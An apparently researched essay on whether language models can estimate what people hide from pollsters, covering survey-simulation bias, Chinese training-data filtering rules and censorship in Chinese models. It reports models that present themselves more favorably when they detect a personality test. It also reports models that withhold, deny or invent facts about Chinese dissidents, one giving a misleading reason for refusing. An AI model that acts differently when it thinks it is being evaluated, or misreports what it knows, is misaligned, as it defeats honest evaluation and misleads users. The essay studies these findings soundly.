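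When GPT-4 received the same personality items 20 at a time instead of one at a time, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores on the four more admired traits rose by between 0.7 and 1.0. The average change was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, enough to move someone from the middle of the population into the top 12%. Every model tested changed in this direction, and the larger and more recent ones tended to change more.

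Salecha and colleagues think the models were responding to signs that they were being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five random items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. GPT-4 also described itself more favorably when told it was taking such a survey, even when the prompt contained only one item. A tendency to agree with survey items could explain only part of this, because GPT-4's scores still moved by 0.54 standard deviations when the team reworded every item to mean the opposite.

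These models are now old, and a personality test is quite different from a question about the government. The result still matters for silicon sampling because persona prompts seldom specify an audience. A prompt that looks like a questionnaire may be enough to elicit the kind of answer people give to questionnaires.

### Prompts meant to reduce the bias

If a question's form encourages socially approved answers, a different form might discourage them. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) repeated Sun and colleagues' method with three newer models and tried several changes to the prompt.

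They measured the bias with a "signed desirability gap". For a simple question, the gap is the share of personas choosing the approved answer minus the share of real respondents choosing it. If 80% of personas and 60% of respondents choose it, the gap is 0.20. For a question with an ordered scale, the gap is the difference between the two average answers, divided by the length of the scale. A positive gap means the model gives more approved answers than people do.

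All three models had a positive average gap across the nine questions with an approved answer. The last three columns of the table show how much each prompt change altered the absolute size of the gap, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Average gap | Average size of gap | Third-person question | Appeal to logic | Promise not to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small version | 0.224 | 0.314 | −0.064 | −0.051 | −0.043 |
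| Llama 3.1, large version | 0.117 | 0.178 | +0.029 | −0.018 | +0.020 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.187 | 0.198 | −0.043 | +0.042 | +0.065 |

The third-person version has the model say how "this respondent" would answer instead of giving its own opinion. It reduced the gap by about a fifth for two of the models, the only improvement in the table consistent enough across questions to be unlikely to be chance. Survey researchers also use indirect questions with people, and promise them that nobody will judge their answers. With GPT-4.1-mini, that promise made the bias reliably worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that talk of sincerity may draw attention to the possibility of being judged. That would fit what Salecha and colleagues found, but the experiment did not test this explanation. A fourth method, reversing the meaning of the question, gave unstable results.

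In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) told GPT-3.5 not to give politically correct answers when it simulated people in six countries. They still found that it did better for Western, English-speaking and developed countries than for others.

Chapala and colleagues note that on every question with an approved answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so some of the gap may reflect a political lean. Two questions that divide left and right only weakly offer a cleaner test, but their results conflict. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 0.30 on drug addiction and a slightly negative one on gender roles. The study also left out base models, so it cannot show how much of the bias comes from post-training.

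A more basic problem is that researchers who choose prompts by comparing the model's estimates with direct surveys will tend to reject prompts that reveal what people conceal. Suppose that 60% of people give the approved answer in a survey but only 50% believe it. A prompt that lowers the model's estimate from 80% to 60% gets a perfect score, while one that lowers it to 50% gets a worse score, even though that estimate matches what people believe.

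### Approval in whose eyes?

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's simulated respondents with real ones in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women in the workforce. It reports that the simulated respondents were on average more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones in all three countries, though the differences were smaller in the two Gulf states.

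A Saudi who wants to please an interviewer may have reason to sound more conservative than they are, while a model that has learned to please American users may make the same person sound more progressive. These two biases can cancel out. Suppose 30% of people in a conservative country say in surveys that they want more women to work, but 40% privately want it. A model that has learned the 30% figure from published surveys and adds 10 points because of a progressive lean will give the right answer. It will appear to have corrected for the pressure on respondents, but it would have added the same 10 points if everyone had answered honestly.

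The lean would make the model less accurate than the survey on a question where people sound more progressive than they are. If 50% said they were willing to pay more for clean energy but only 40% actually were, the same model would estimate 60%, which is twice as far from the truth as the survey. A researcher who checked only the question about women would not find this error.

### Simulating Chinese respondents

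Two studies have compared models' answers with responses to Zuobiao, a large online survey of political attitudes in China. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 did little better than random guessing at predicting responses to the survey's questions about political institutions, individual freedom, the free market, traditionalism and nationalism. It predicted American opinions better, and American votes better still.

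Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) then tested five newer models, three of them Chinese, in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* They randomly selected 2,000 of the survey's more than 470,000 respondents and gave the models each person's sex, age, education and income. A model scored a point each time it chose the same answer as that person.

On average, 57% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were invalid, and in the worst case 99.6% were. Qi and colleagues think censorship probably played a part, especially on questions related to China. But DeepSeek-R1 also writes out long chains of reasoning, which often ran past the length limit before it reached an answer, and its accuracy was low on American subjects as well. The rate of invalid responses is therefore a poor measure of censorship.

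On whether a rich person deserves better medical services, Qwen2.5 matched 55% of the low-income respondents, while DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each matched between 11% and 14%. Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for all but one of the 878 low-income personas, and 55% of the real people happened to have chosen that answer, so its higher score isn't evidence that it understood poor people in China better. Among personas without a college degree, it gave one answer 96% of the time.

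Writing the prompts in Chinese improved the accuracy of most models on the question about medical services but made no consistent difference elsewhere.

Even a model with a perfect score would have reproduced only stated opinion, because Zuobiao records what people were willing to enter on a website. Few people would fear a question about medical services for the rich, but people might be more careful with one about political institutions. If 20 out of 100 respondents hid their real view on such a question, a model that correctly predicted everyone's private opinion would score at most 80%, while one that predicted exactly how people falsify their answers would score 100%. The respondents were also unusual, since 83% of the 2,000 in the second study had a college degree.

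### List experiments on the models themselves

A model may also give one answer to a direct question and imply another when the question is indirect. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) looked for such differences using list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The control list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The treatment list added a claim that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Each model was given each list 100 times and reported only how many statements it agreed with.

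The totals implied some agreement with mass surveillance in all three models. Claude and Gemini also showed some agreement with the other three claims, but GPT-5 showed almost none. Chupilkin then asked for a plain yes or no. Claude answered no to all four claims, while Gemini and GPT-5 answered yes only to the one about surveillance. As a check, Chupilkin replaced the sensitive claim with a false one, that the Sun rises in the west. Adding this claim to the list did not raise the totals, so the models were not simply reporting larger numbers for longer lists.

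Chupilkin reads the difference between direct and indirect answers as a sign that the models suppress some views. One reason to doubt this is that the list does not conceal the models' answers. In a human list experiment, the harmless items provide cover because people disagree about them. Here those items have known answers, so any competent model will count two, and a total of three reveals agreement with the sensitive claim as clearly as a "yes" would. The models may have answered differently because counting statements is a different task from judging one, or because a claim that something "can sometimes be justified" looks more like a fact when it appears beside facts about dolphins.

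A better check would use a harmless but debatable claim, such as that school uniforms can sometimes be justified. If Claude agreed with that claim equally often in a list and when asked directly, the difference on torture would be more convincing. Frye and colleagues did something similar when they put Fidel Castro on their Russian lists.

The experiment tests the models, not any group of people. One hundred answers from GPT-5 are 100 draws from a single system, and even complete agreement among them would not show how many Americans or Russians accept mass surveillance. Chupilkin acknowledges that the method reveals only tendencies that may affect a model's answers in some situations, not its fundamental beliefs.

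A researcher could instead show a control list to half of a set of simulated Russians and a treatment list to the other half. But simulated people have nobody to fear, so a list cannot make them more candid. If the lists produced a lower estimate of support for a leader than the direct question did, the model might have learned how frightened people answer surveys, or it might have miscounted, as real Russians apparently did when Castro was on the list.

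### Why a believable estimate proves little

Suppose 92% of people in some country tell interviewers they support the government, a list experiment puts support at 60%, and a model estimates 75%. At least four explanations fit the model's figure equally well, so its position between the other two doesn't show that it is a sensible compromise.

| What the model may be doing | How it arrives at 75% | How to check |
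|---|---|---|
| Inferring private opinion correctly | Support really is 75%, and the list experiment undercounts by 15 points | The model should also be right on new questions |
| Mixing published results | It gives about equal weight to reports of the 92% and the 60% | The estimate should change when no list results have been published |
| Hedging | It moves the 92% about two-fifths of the way towards an even split | It should do the same on harmless questions |
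| Mixing local and foreign writing | It gives equal weight to local text that implies 92% and foreign text that implies 58% | The estimate should change with the language of the prompt |

The first explanation is plausible, because an undercount of 15 points is at the low end of what Frye and colleagues found for Castro. We therefore can't tell from the gap between the model and the list experiment which of them is wrong.

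Some checks are easy to run with harmless questions. If 92% of people say they are satisfied with their family life and the model estimates 75% for that too, it is probably hedging. But passing such checks rules out only a few bad explanations, because a model could give sensible answers to harmless questions and still fail to estimate what people conceal.

When models' answers agree with other evidence, the reason can also be unclear. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' answers leaned towards Russia or Ukraine in different languages. The answers tended to lean further towards Russia in the languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably, according to a Pew survey covering 35 countries. They also leaned further towards Russia where governments had more often failed to support United Nations resolutions on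 the war, with a correlation of 0.38 across 183 countries. The models could have picked up the views of citizens, governments or the newspapers that both read. Countries where the public and the government disagree would be the most useful for separating these explanations, but in a dictatorship that disagreement is what the researcher is trying to measure.

### Correcting a model with human answers

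For ordinary questions there is a good remedy, which is to interview a small number of people and use their answers to correct the model. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested it on American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The corrected estimate is

λ*M* + (*H* − λ*m*),

where *M* is the model's average answer for the whole population, *H* is the average answer from a small sample of real people, and *m* is the model's average prediction for those same people. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which relies on it fully. The term in brackets measures how wrong the model was about the people in the sample, and the formula assumes that it is equally wrong about everyone else.

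Before the correction, four ways of simulating the answers missed the true average by 35% to 86%, averaged over the three questions. With 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ, the correction reduced these errors to between 3% and 5%.

The human answers still provide most of the information, though. The best values of λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the formula gave the model little weight. In the most favourable case, adding the model made 100 human answers as informative as about 114 would have been alone. This is a useful saving for a polling company, but the accuracy of the result depends on whether those 100 people answered honestly.

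In the earlier example, *M* and *m* are both 75% and *H* is 92%. With λ at 1, the corrected estimate is 75 + (92 − 75) = 92%. With λ at 0.3, it is 22.5 + (92 − 22.5), also 92%. The result is the same for any λ because the method is designed to estimate what people say. If private support were really 60%, the correction would have increased the error from 15 points to 32. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that they treat survey answers as the truth, which is reasonable for questions about what Americans ate the day before.

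Replacing the direct question with a list experiment would not make the method work with a sample this small. With 50 people in each group and the same spread of answers as in the earlier examples, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 39 percentage points. A list experiment large enough to be useful would already give the researcher an estimate of private opinion without the model. The model might still help extend that estimate to regions or age groups with few respondents, but only if it correctly predicted how concealment differs between them.

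### The missing comparison

The obvious next step is to compare a model's estimate of private opinion in a population with the result of a list experiment there. Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that does this. They also found none that compares a model's estimates with votes or surveys held after a regime fell, though it is less certain that no such study exists. Verasight compared its Senate forecasts with a secret ballot, but only in the United States.

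The lack of such tests is surprising, since results from list experiments on Putin, Xi and the war in Ukraine are public and a model costs little to run. But a current model's training data probably includes those results, so a convincing test needs a model whose training ended before the results it is tested against were published.

### A test that could settle the question

One version would use new list experiments on perhaps 20 questions, some dangerous to answer honestly and some harmless, with none covered by earlier list experiments. Before interviewing anyone, researchers would fix the model, the prompts and the scoring method, cut off the model's web access, and publish its estimates. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used this kind of advance registration to study whether simulated respondents can help test a questionnaire.

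Fixing the prompt in advance matters because a researcher who tries 50 prompts will probably find one that fits. The choice of what to fit can also mislead. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the match with the overall distribution of answers. Researchers should also register estimates from both base and post-trained models, obtained both by simulating respondents and by asking directly for the distribution. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes these two methods and finds that base and post-trained models have different strengths.

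A test should have the model predict the gap between direct and list answers on each question, because a model can get the level of support roughly right by copying an ordinary poll. Suppose the true gaps on four questions are 2, 5, 20 and 25 points. Someone who knew only the average gap, and guessed 13 points for every question, would be off by an average of 9.5 points. A model that predicted gaps of 5, 5, 15 and 20 would be off by an average of about 3, which would show that it could tell which opinions people hide. The model should also have to beat specialists on the country, who could guess fairly well which questions are dangerous.

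Researchers would need about 8,500 people in each group to bring the margin of error on a list estimate down to 3 points. They would also need to include harmless comparison items, such as Castro, in the lists to estimate how much of each gap came from careless counting. Even then, people who distrust the list would still hide their views, and a model that estimated those views correctly would seem to be wrong.

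The other version would use future events or past ones. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, a year after the training text of Llama 3.1 ended. Anyone can still download that model and ask it what Syrians thought of Assad in 2023. Finding out what they actually thought is harder, because Kuran's model implies that people will start to hide their support for a ruler once the opposition has won. A survey taken afterwards could be as misleading as one taken before, in the opposite direction.

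A free and secret ballot soon after the fall would be better evidence. East Germany held one in March 1990, four months after the Berlin Wall opened. Researchers could train a base model only on text published before the autumn of 1989 and have it estimate support for the ruling party. They would have to remove later introductions, footnotes and catalogue entries from the scanned documents, since any of these could reveal the result. They would also have to skip the usual post-training, because the people who write the examples know the result. If the model could predict West German elections but not the East German one, its failure would probably be due to what East Germans had left unwritten and not to a general lack of ability.

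Four months is long enough for people to change their minds, and a correct prediction of one election could be luck. The choice of countries could also make the model look more accurate than it is. Regimes that collapse are likely to have had a lot of hidden opposition, so a model that always predicted a discontented majority would do well on them. The test would need to include countries where that prediction is wrong, such as Bulgaria, where the renamed Communist Party won the free election of June 1990.

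## Can filtering the training data remove the signal?

Fear and censorship thin out a country's political writing before a developer collects any of it. The developer can thin it out further by data filtering, which means removing chosen documents before training. Experiments show that filtering can leave a model with almost no knowledge of a technical subject. An opinion is probably harder to remove, because people express it in many kinds of ordinary writing. But a filter can easily make an opinion look rarer than it is, which is enough to ruin an estimate of how many people hold it.

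### What China requires before training

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. A report by Xinhua, the state news agency, still treated them as current in September 2026 (*China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). The Measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must use training data from lawful sources and explain those sources to inspectors on request, but the Measures set no numerical limit on banned content. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft held companies responsible for the legitimacy of their pretraining sources, but the government dropped that wording.

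The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. As far as these rules go, a Chinese university could train a model on unfiltered text for its own research.

The numbers come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is more detailed than the 2024 draft. A developer must check a random sample from each source before collecting it and another sample afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not train on that source. Everything from the remaining sources must then be filtered.

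The 5% allowance applies to all banned content, not only dissent. The banned category covers 29 risks, including separatism, obscenity, age discrimination and breach of copyright. But CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a related draft, notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

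Because the limit applies to whole sources, it can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose 60,000 of a forum's million posts break the rules. The developer has to discard the whole forum, including the 940,000 posts that broke no rule. If only 40,000 posts broke the rules, the developer could keep every post that passed the filter.

Whether data passes also depends heavily on what counts as a source, which can be a single website, a data supplier or an open training dataset. A forum where 20% of pages break the rules would fail if checked on its own. Inside an open dataset a hundred times its size, it would add only 0.2 percentage points to the share of rule-breaking pages, and the dataset could still pass.

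After filtering, assessors inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. They also run an automated check on at least a tenth of the data, which requires 98%. Up to 4% of the text could therefore break the rules and still pass the manual check, which would be 7.6 million documents in a collection of 190 million.

Developers may use text from abroad, which here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, if they combine it with domestic text in a reasonable proportion. The companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), applies the same condition to each batch of training data. Neither standard gives a figure for "reasonable".

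CSET, which translated the final State Administration for Market Regulation standard, thinks it is unclear whether the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts on companies that release new models so quickly. Xinhua, citing the internet regulator, reports that the makers of Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other chatbots have tightened their review of training content, but it does not report what they removed.

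### How a filter works and what it misses

After dropping the worst sources, a developer usually starts with a list of keywords, because searching billions of documents for them takes little computing power. The Chinese standard's assessment guide recommends at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks it lists under socialist values, and an update at least once a week. A classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, can then assess the documents more closely and give each one a score. The developer deletes those that score above a chosen threshold, and people check samples of the result.

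Keyword filters remove some permitted text and miss some prohibited text. A party newspaper that denounces separatists uses many of the same words as a separatist pamphlet, so a simple keyword list would catch both. The companion standard therefore requires a library of ambiguous terms, text classifiers, and separate tools for each language.

Euphemisms are a problem for any list of banned words, though less so for a training filter than for a censor who has to act within minutes. The developer can run this week's list over last year's posts and catch codes that censors have worked out since. But some codes use words too common to ban. A filter that deleted every mention of Li Gang, the official whose name became a joke about privilege, would also delete mentions of everyone else in China with that name.

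Irony is even harder to filter. Suppose a street floods for the third time in a year and a resident writes, "Another triumph for our drainage bureau." The post contains no banned word, and a classifier trained to detect hostile language may score it as praise. Recognising the complaint requires information about the flood. A language model trained on the whole discussion might connect the post to the flood and pick up the complaint that the filter missed, or it might take the post literally and treat it as evidence that residents admire the bureau.

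Xinhua reports that Beijing's authorities have told platforms to get better at detecting "new variants of banned material". That suggests variants get through, but the campaign also covered faked videos and obscenity, and the report gives no figure for how often political euphemisms evade detection.

### The best evidence that filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This scale is small by current standards but large for an experiment that requires pretraining the same model repeatedly.

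They had another language model list terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and treated any training document containing two or more of those terms as suspect. Their strict filter deleted every suspect document, 8.42% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the data for the final phase of training and approved nearly half of them. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

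On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss on subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the dangerous subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. Other researchers have usually needed no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

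If filtering worked as well on an opinion, the model would never have learned it, so a clever prompt would not bring it out. But a refusal taught in post-training can leave the knowledge in place.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them the summary of a scientific article that contained the answer, they answered well. A researcher could give a filtered model a hundred interviews with recent emigrants and ask what the interviews have in common. The model may do this competently, but the evidence about opinion then comes from the interviews, and the researcher has to judge how well emigrants represent the people who stayed.

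Filtering seems to work on larger models too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used it to remove medical knowledge from models of many sizes, and it became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered ones to reach the same performance on medical text. They also found that deleting individual tokens damaged other abilities less than deleting whole documents.

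Using token filtering to remove opinions could distort the text in a way that is hard to notice. If the filter removes "corrupt" from "the corrupt mayor opened a bridge", a model can still learn about mayors and bridges from the sentence. A search of the filtered collection would find plenty of text about the mayor but no criticism.

### Piecing a deleted fact together

Deleting every statement of a fact may leave hints that let a model work it out. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on sets of hints. In one task, the hints were distances between known cities and an unknown place called "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added random errors to the distances.

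The distances identify Paris only when combined. After training, the model could often name the city or its country and answer questions about what people eat there, without seeing any of the distances again or writing out its reasoning.

Another of the five tasks is closer to an opinion poll. The researchers trained the models on the results of individual flips of biased coins, and the models could then report which side a coin was more likely to land on. One flip does not reveal a coin's bias, just as one post does not reveal what share of a population agrees with it.

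The models were unreliable, though. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions in a third task, and smaller models had particular trouble with complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. The training also helped with this kind of inference more than usual, because it included about 5,000 short examples for each hidden city. In pretraining, the hints would be scattered among billions of documents on other subjects. Treutlein and colleagues leave open how much such inference matters in practice.

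*Deep Ignorance* is some evidence that a model can't easily infer deleted material from hints in the documents that remain. The filtered models were trained on more than nine-tenths of the original documents, presumably including some hints about the deleted biology, and still did no better than chance on the open questions. But those models were small, and the subject was difficult. A current model might do better with the same hints.

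Preference falsification creates a further problem, because fear pushes people's statements in one direction. The distances had only random errors, which roughly cancel out over thousands of examples. Preference falsification is more like measuring every distance from Brussels and labelling it as a distance from Paris. Trained on those distances, the model would have concluded that the city was Brussels. Being excellent at combining hints doesn't protect a model from this kind of error, because it will combine false hints just as well.

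Later work suggests that models can also pick up an outlook from behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained only to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risk-takers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises another study by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

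A filter that removes political statements but leaves the jokes, complaints and turns of phrase that go with them may therefore leave much of the outlook too. However, these experiments changed how a model behaves, and being able to imitate a dissident doesn't necessarily mean a model can estimate how many dissidents there are.

Models may also learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes research in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training text supported the reliable sources. By the same process, a model might learn to discount a party newspaper if ordinary people's posts keep contradicting it. A political filter would remove many of those posts, leaving the model with less evidence that the newspaper is unreliable.

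### Are opinions like dangerous facts?

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked less well for researchers who tried to remove toxic text. Maini and colleagues, and separately Kenneth Li and colleagues, trained models on data without toxic text, then gave them safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini's team, the filtered models did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

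They speculate that this is because knowledge and propensities behave differently. Detailed knowledge of a virus is precise and comes from a small part of the training text. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn these behaviors from almost any part of the text.

A political attitude looks more like a propensity than a fact. Someone can learn to resent officials from a novel, a hospital review or a joke about parking fines. But the share of citizens who resent officials is a fact, even though the evidence for it is spread as widely as the attitude. To estimate that share, a model needs information about people, whether or not it has acquired the attitude. The results on toxic text are therefore only a partial guide to whether filtering would remove the signal.

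The more widely the evidence is spread, the more useful text a filter must delete to remove it. Suppose that open criticism of the government appears in 2% of documents and indirect signs of discontent appear in another 20%. Deleting only the 2% would do little harm to the model but would leave most of the signs. Deleting all 22% would remove much of the text from which a model learns about hospitals, prices, family life and humour. A company would have to weigh a politically safer model against a worse product.

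O'Brien and colleagues deleted more than 8% of their documents without measurably harming their models' other abilities, and better filters could delete less, so the harm from filtering can be overstated. But they removed a technical vocabulary and tested the models mostly on other subjects. Neither they nor Rathi and Radford removed an opinion, so their figures do not show how much harm that would do.

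The experiment would be easiest in a country with free speech and good polls. Researchers could train two models from scratch on American text, removing every document that expresses opposition to the death penalty from one model's training data. They could then compare the models' general abilities and ask each what share of Americans oppose the death penalty. If the filtered model's answer were still close to the polls, the indirect evidence left in its data would have been enough to estimate the opposition. The researchers would have to delete reports of the polls from both sets of training data, because otherwise the models could repeat poll results they had memorized.

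Adding hostile text may be a poor substitute for deletion. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on biology documents that another model had rewritten to be false. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Propaganda could have a similar effect, since an editorial attacking people who demand free elections also shows that such people exist.

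### Chinese models with American values

Removing forbidden opinions from the training text does not replace them with the opinions of local people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One measured moral concerns such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The other consisted of 19 items from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. They compared the pattern of each model's answers with those of Chinese and American respondents, who numbered more than 5,000 for the World Values Survey.

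On both questionnaires, the models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, this tendency was only about a tenth weaker in the Chinese models than in the American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese weakened it slightly, as did telling a model that it was Chinese. Like American respondents, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

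Haslett and colleagues' measure of similarity may explain a little of this. On the moral questionnaire, even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the models' answers were closer to the Americans' by a much wider margin.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes, because companies keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English, Chinese companies may have trained some models on the output of American ones, and post-training that stresses avoiding harm may favour answers that Americans also give. A political filter would do little about any of these. For example, an American view of divorce does not incite subversion, so it can easily pass a Chinese filter.

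All ten Chinese models came out before November 2025, so the study does not test the current standard. It also provides little evidence about politics, because Chinese respondents had not answered the survey's questions about political regimes. The human answers are stated opinions, and some Chinese respondents may be more tolerant of casual sex than they told an interviewer. If so, the models were less wrong about private opinion than they appear.

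Subject to those limits, the result suggests that a model's country of origin is not a reliable guide to whose opinions it reflects. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese-language answers lean pro-government, so a single model could give the official view of the Party and an American view of divorce, without matching Chinese citizens' opinions on either.

### Making an opinion rare without removing it

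Filtering the training data can leave a model able to express an opinion but not to estimate how common it is. Suppose people write 400,000 critical posts about their government and 600,000 favourable ones. A filter deletes 95% of the critical posts and wrongly deletes 1% of the favourable ones.

| | Critical posts | Favourable posts | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 400,000 | 600,000 | 40% |
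| After filtering | 20,000 | 594,000 | 3.3% |

Twenty thousand posts might be enough for the model to learn to write convincingly as a critic of the government. But the training text would still suggest that about 3% of people are critics, and a convincing imitation is no evidence that this percentage is right.

The company that ran the filter could correct the figure by dividing the 20,000 remaining critical posts by the 5% that escaped, which recovers the original 400,000. China's companion standard requires developers to record how they filtered their data, so a company may well have the records to do this. An outsider would have to guess what share of critical posts the filter caught. A guess of 90% instead of the true 95% would put the critical share at 25% instead of 40%. Even a perfect correction would leave out opinions that people were afraid to write.

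Filters with no political purpose can also change the balance of opinion in the training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer removed duplicates, near-duplicates, sexual content and personal data from its training text. If a thousand websites copy the same official article, removing duplicates leaves one copy, while a thousand complaints in people's own words all remain. This could make a collection full of copied state news less one-sided. But if a thousand people repost the same protest letter, only one copy of the letter remains.

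Comparisons between groups may survive filtering better than totals do. Suppose 60% of young people's posts and 30% of older people's are critical, and a filter deletes 95% of the critical posts in both groups but no others. The critical shares fall to 7% and 2%. Both figures are far too low to use as estimates, but the share is still higher among young people. Their ratio of critical to non-critical posts is still 3.5 times that of older people, the same as before filtering.

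This works only if the filter catches the same share of critical posts from both groups. If young people use more slang and irony, so that the filter catches only 80% of their critical posts, their critical share after filtering is 23% instead of 7%. The odds that a remaining post is critical are then 14 times as high among young people as among older people, and a model trained on that text would learn a much wider gap between the generations than the real one.

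## What censoring a model's answers does to its honesty

A developer can filter a model's training data to keep it from learning about an opinion, or let it learn the opinion and then use post-training to make it refuse certain questions or give the official answer. Someone asking the model about public opinion needs to know which method the developer used.

### Ignorance, withholding and dishonesty

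Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, while he was in a Chinese prison for calling for an end to one-party rule. Suppose someone asks three models who he was. The first model's developer removed every mention of him from the training text, so that model is ignorant. It may say so or guess, and a wrong guess is a mistake, not a lie. The second model learned about him but replies that it cannot discuss him, which is withholding. The third learned about him but answers that he never went to prison. That model is dishonest, which here means only that it denies what it has learned, not that it intends to deceive anyone.

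Filtering a model's training data tends to leave the model ignorant of what was removed, as it did in the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dangerous biology. Post-training can teach a model to withhold what it knows or to answer dishonestly, depending on which answers the developer rewards.

A reader often cannot tell from one answer which of these is at work. A false statement about Liu could be a guess by an ignorant model or a denial by an informed one. Calling it dishonest requires separate evidence that the model had learned the truth, such as correct answers on other occasions. "I don't know" is equally ambiguous, because it is honest only if the model doesn't know. A model can also withhold the one fact the user needed while saying only true things, and the user has no way of noticing the omission.

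### Chinese and American models on political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. For most models, they asked every question in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key points. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

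| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals. BaiChuan seems no less accurate than the GPT models, but it answered far fewer questions. If the error rates are shares of all responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about a third of DeepSeek's.

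Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, which may be true. Others avoided the point, such as an answer about internet censorship that said the government manages the internet according to law but left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Others were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

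Pan and Xu point out that a model may also make things up when its training text contained little about a subject, so the invented answers may not be dishonest. Their refusal rate combines open withholding with claims of ignorance that may be false, because they detected refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "I cannot", "I do not have" and "I do not know". ChatGLM sometimes replied that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information", which is a refusal with a misleading reason. The study is good evidence that Chinese models tell users less about these subjects, but it can't show how often they deny something they have learned.

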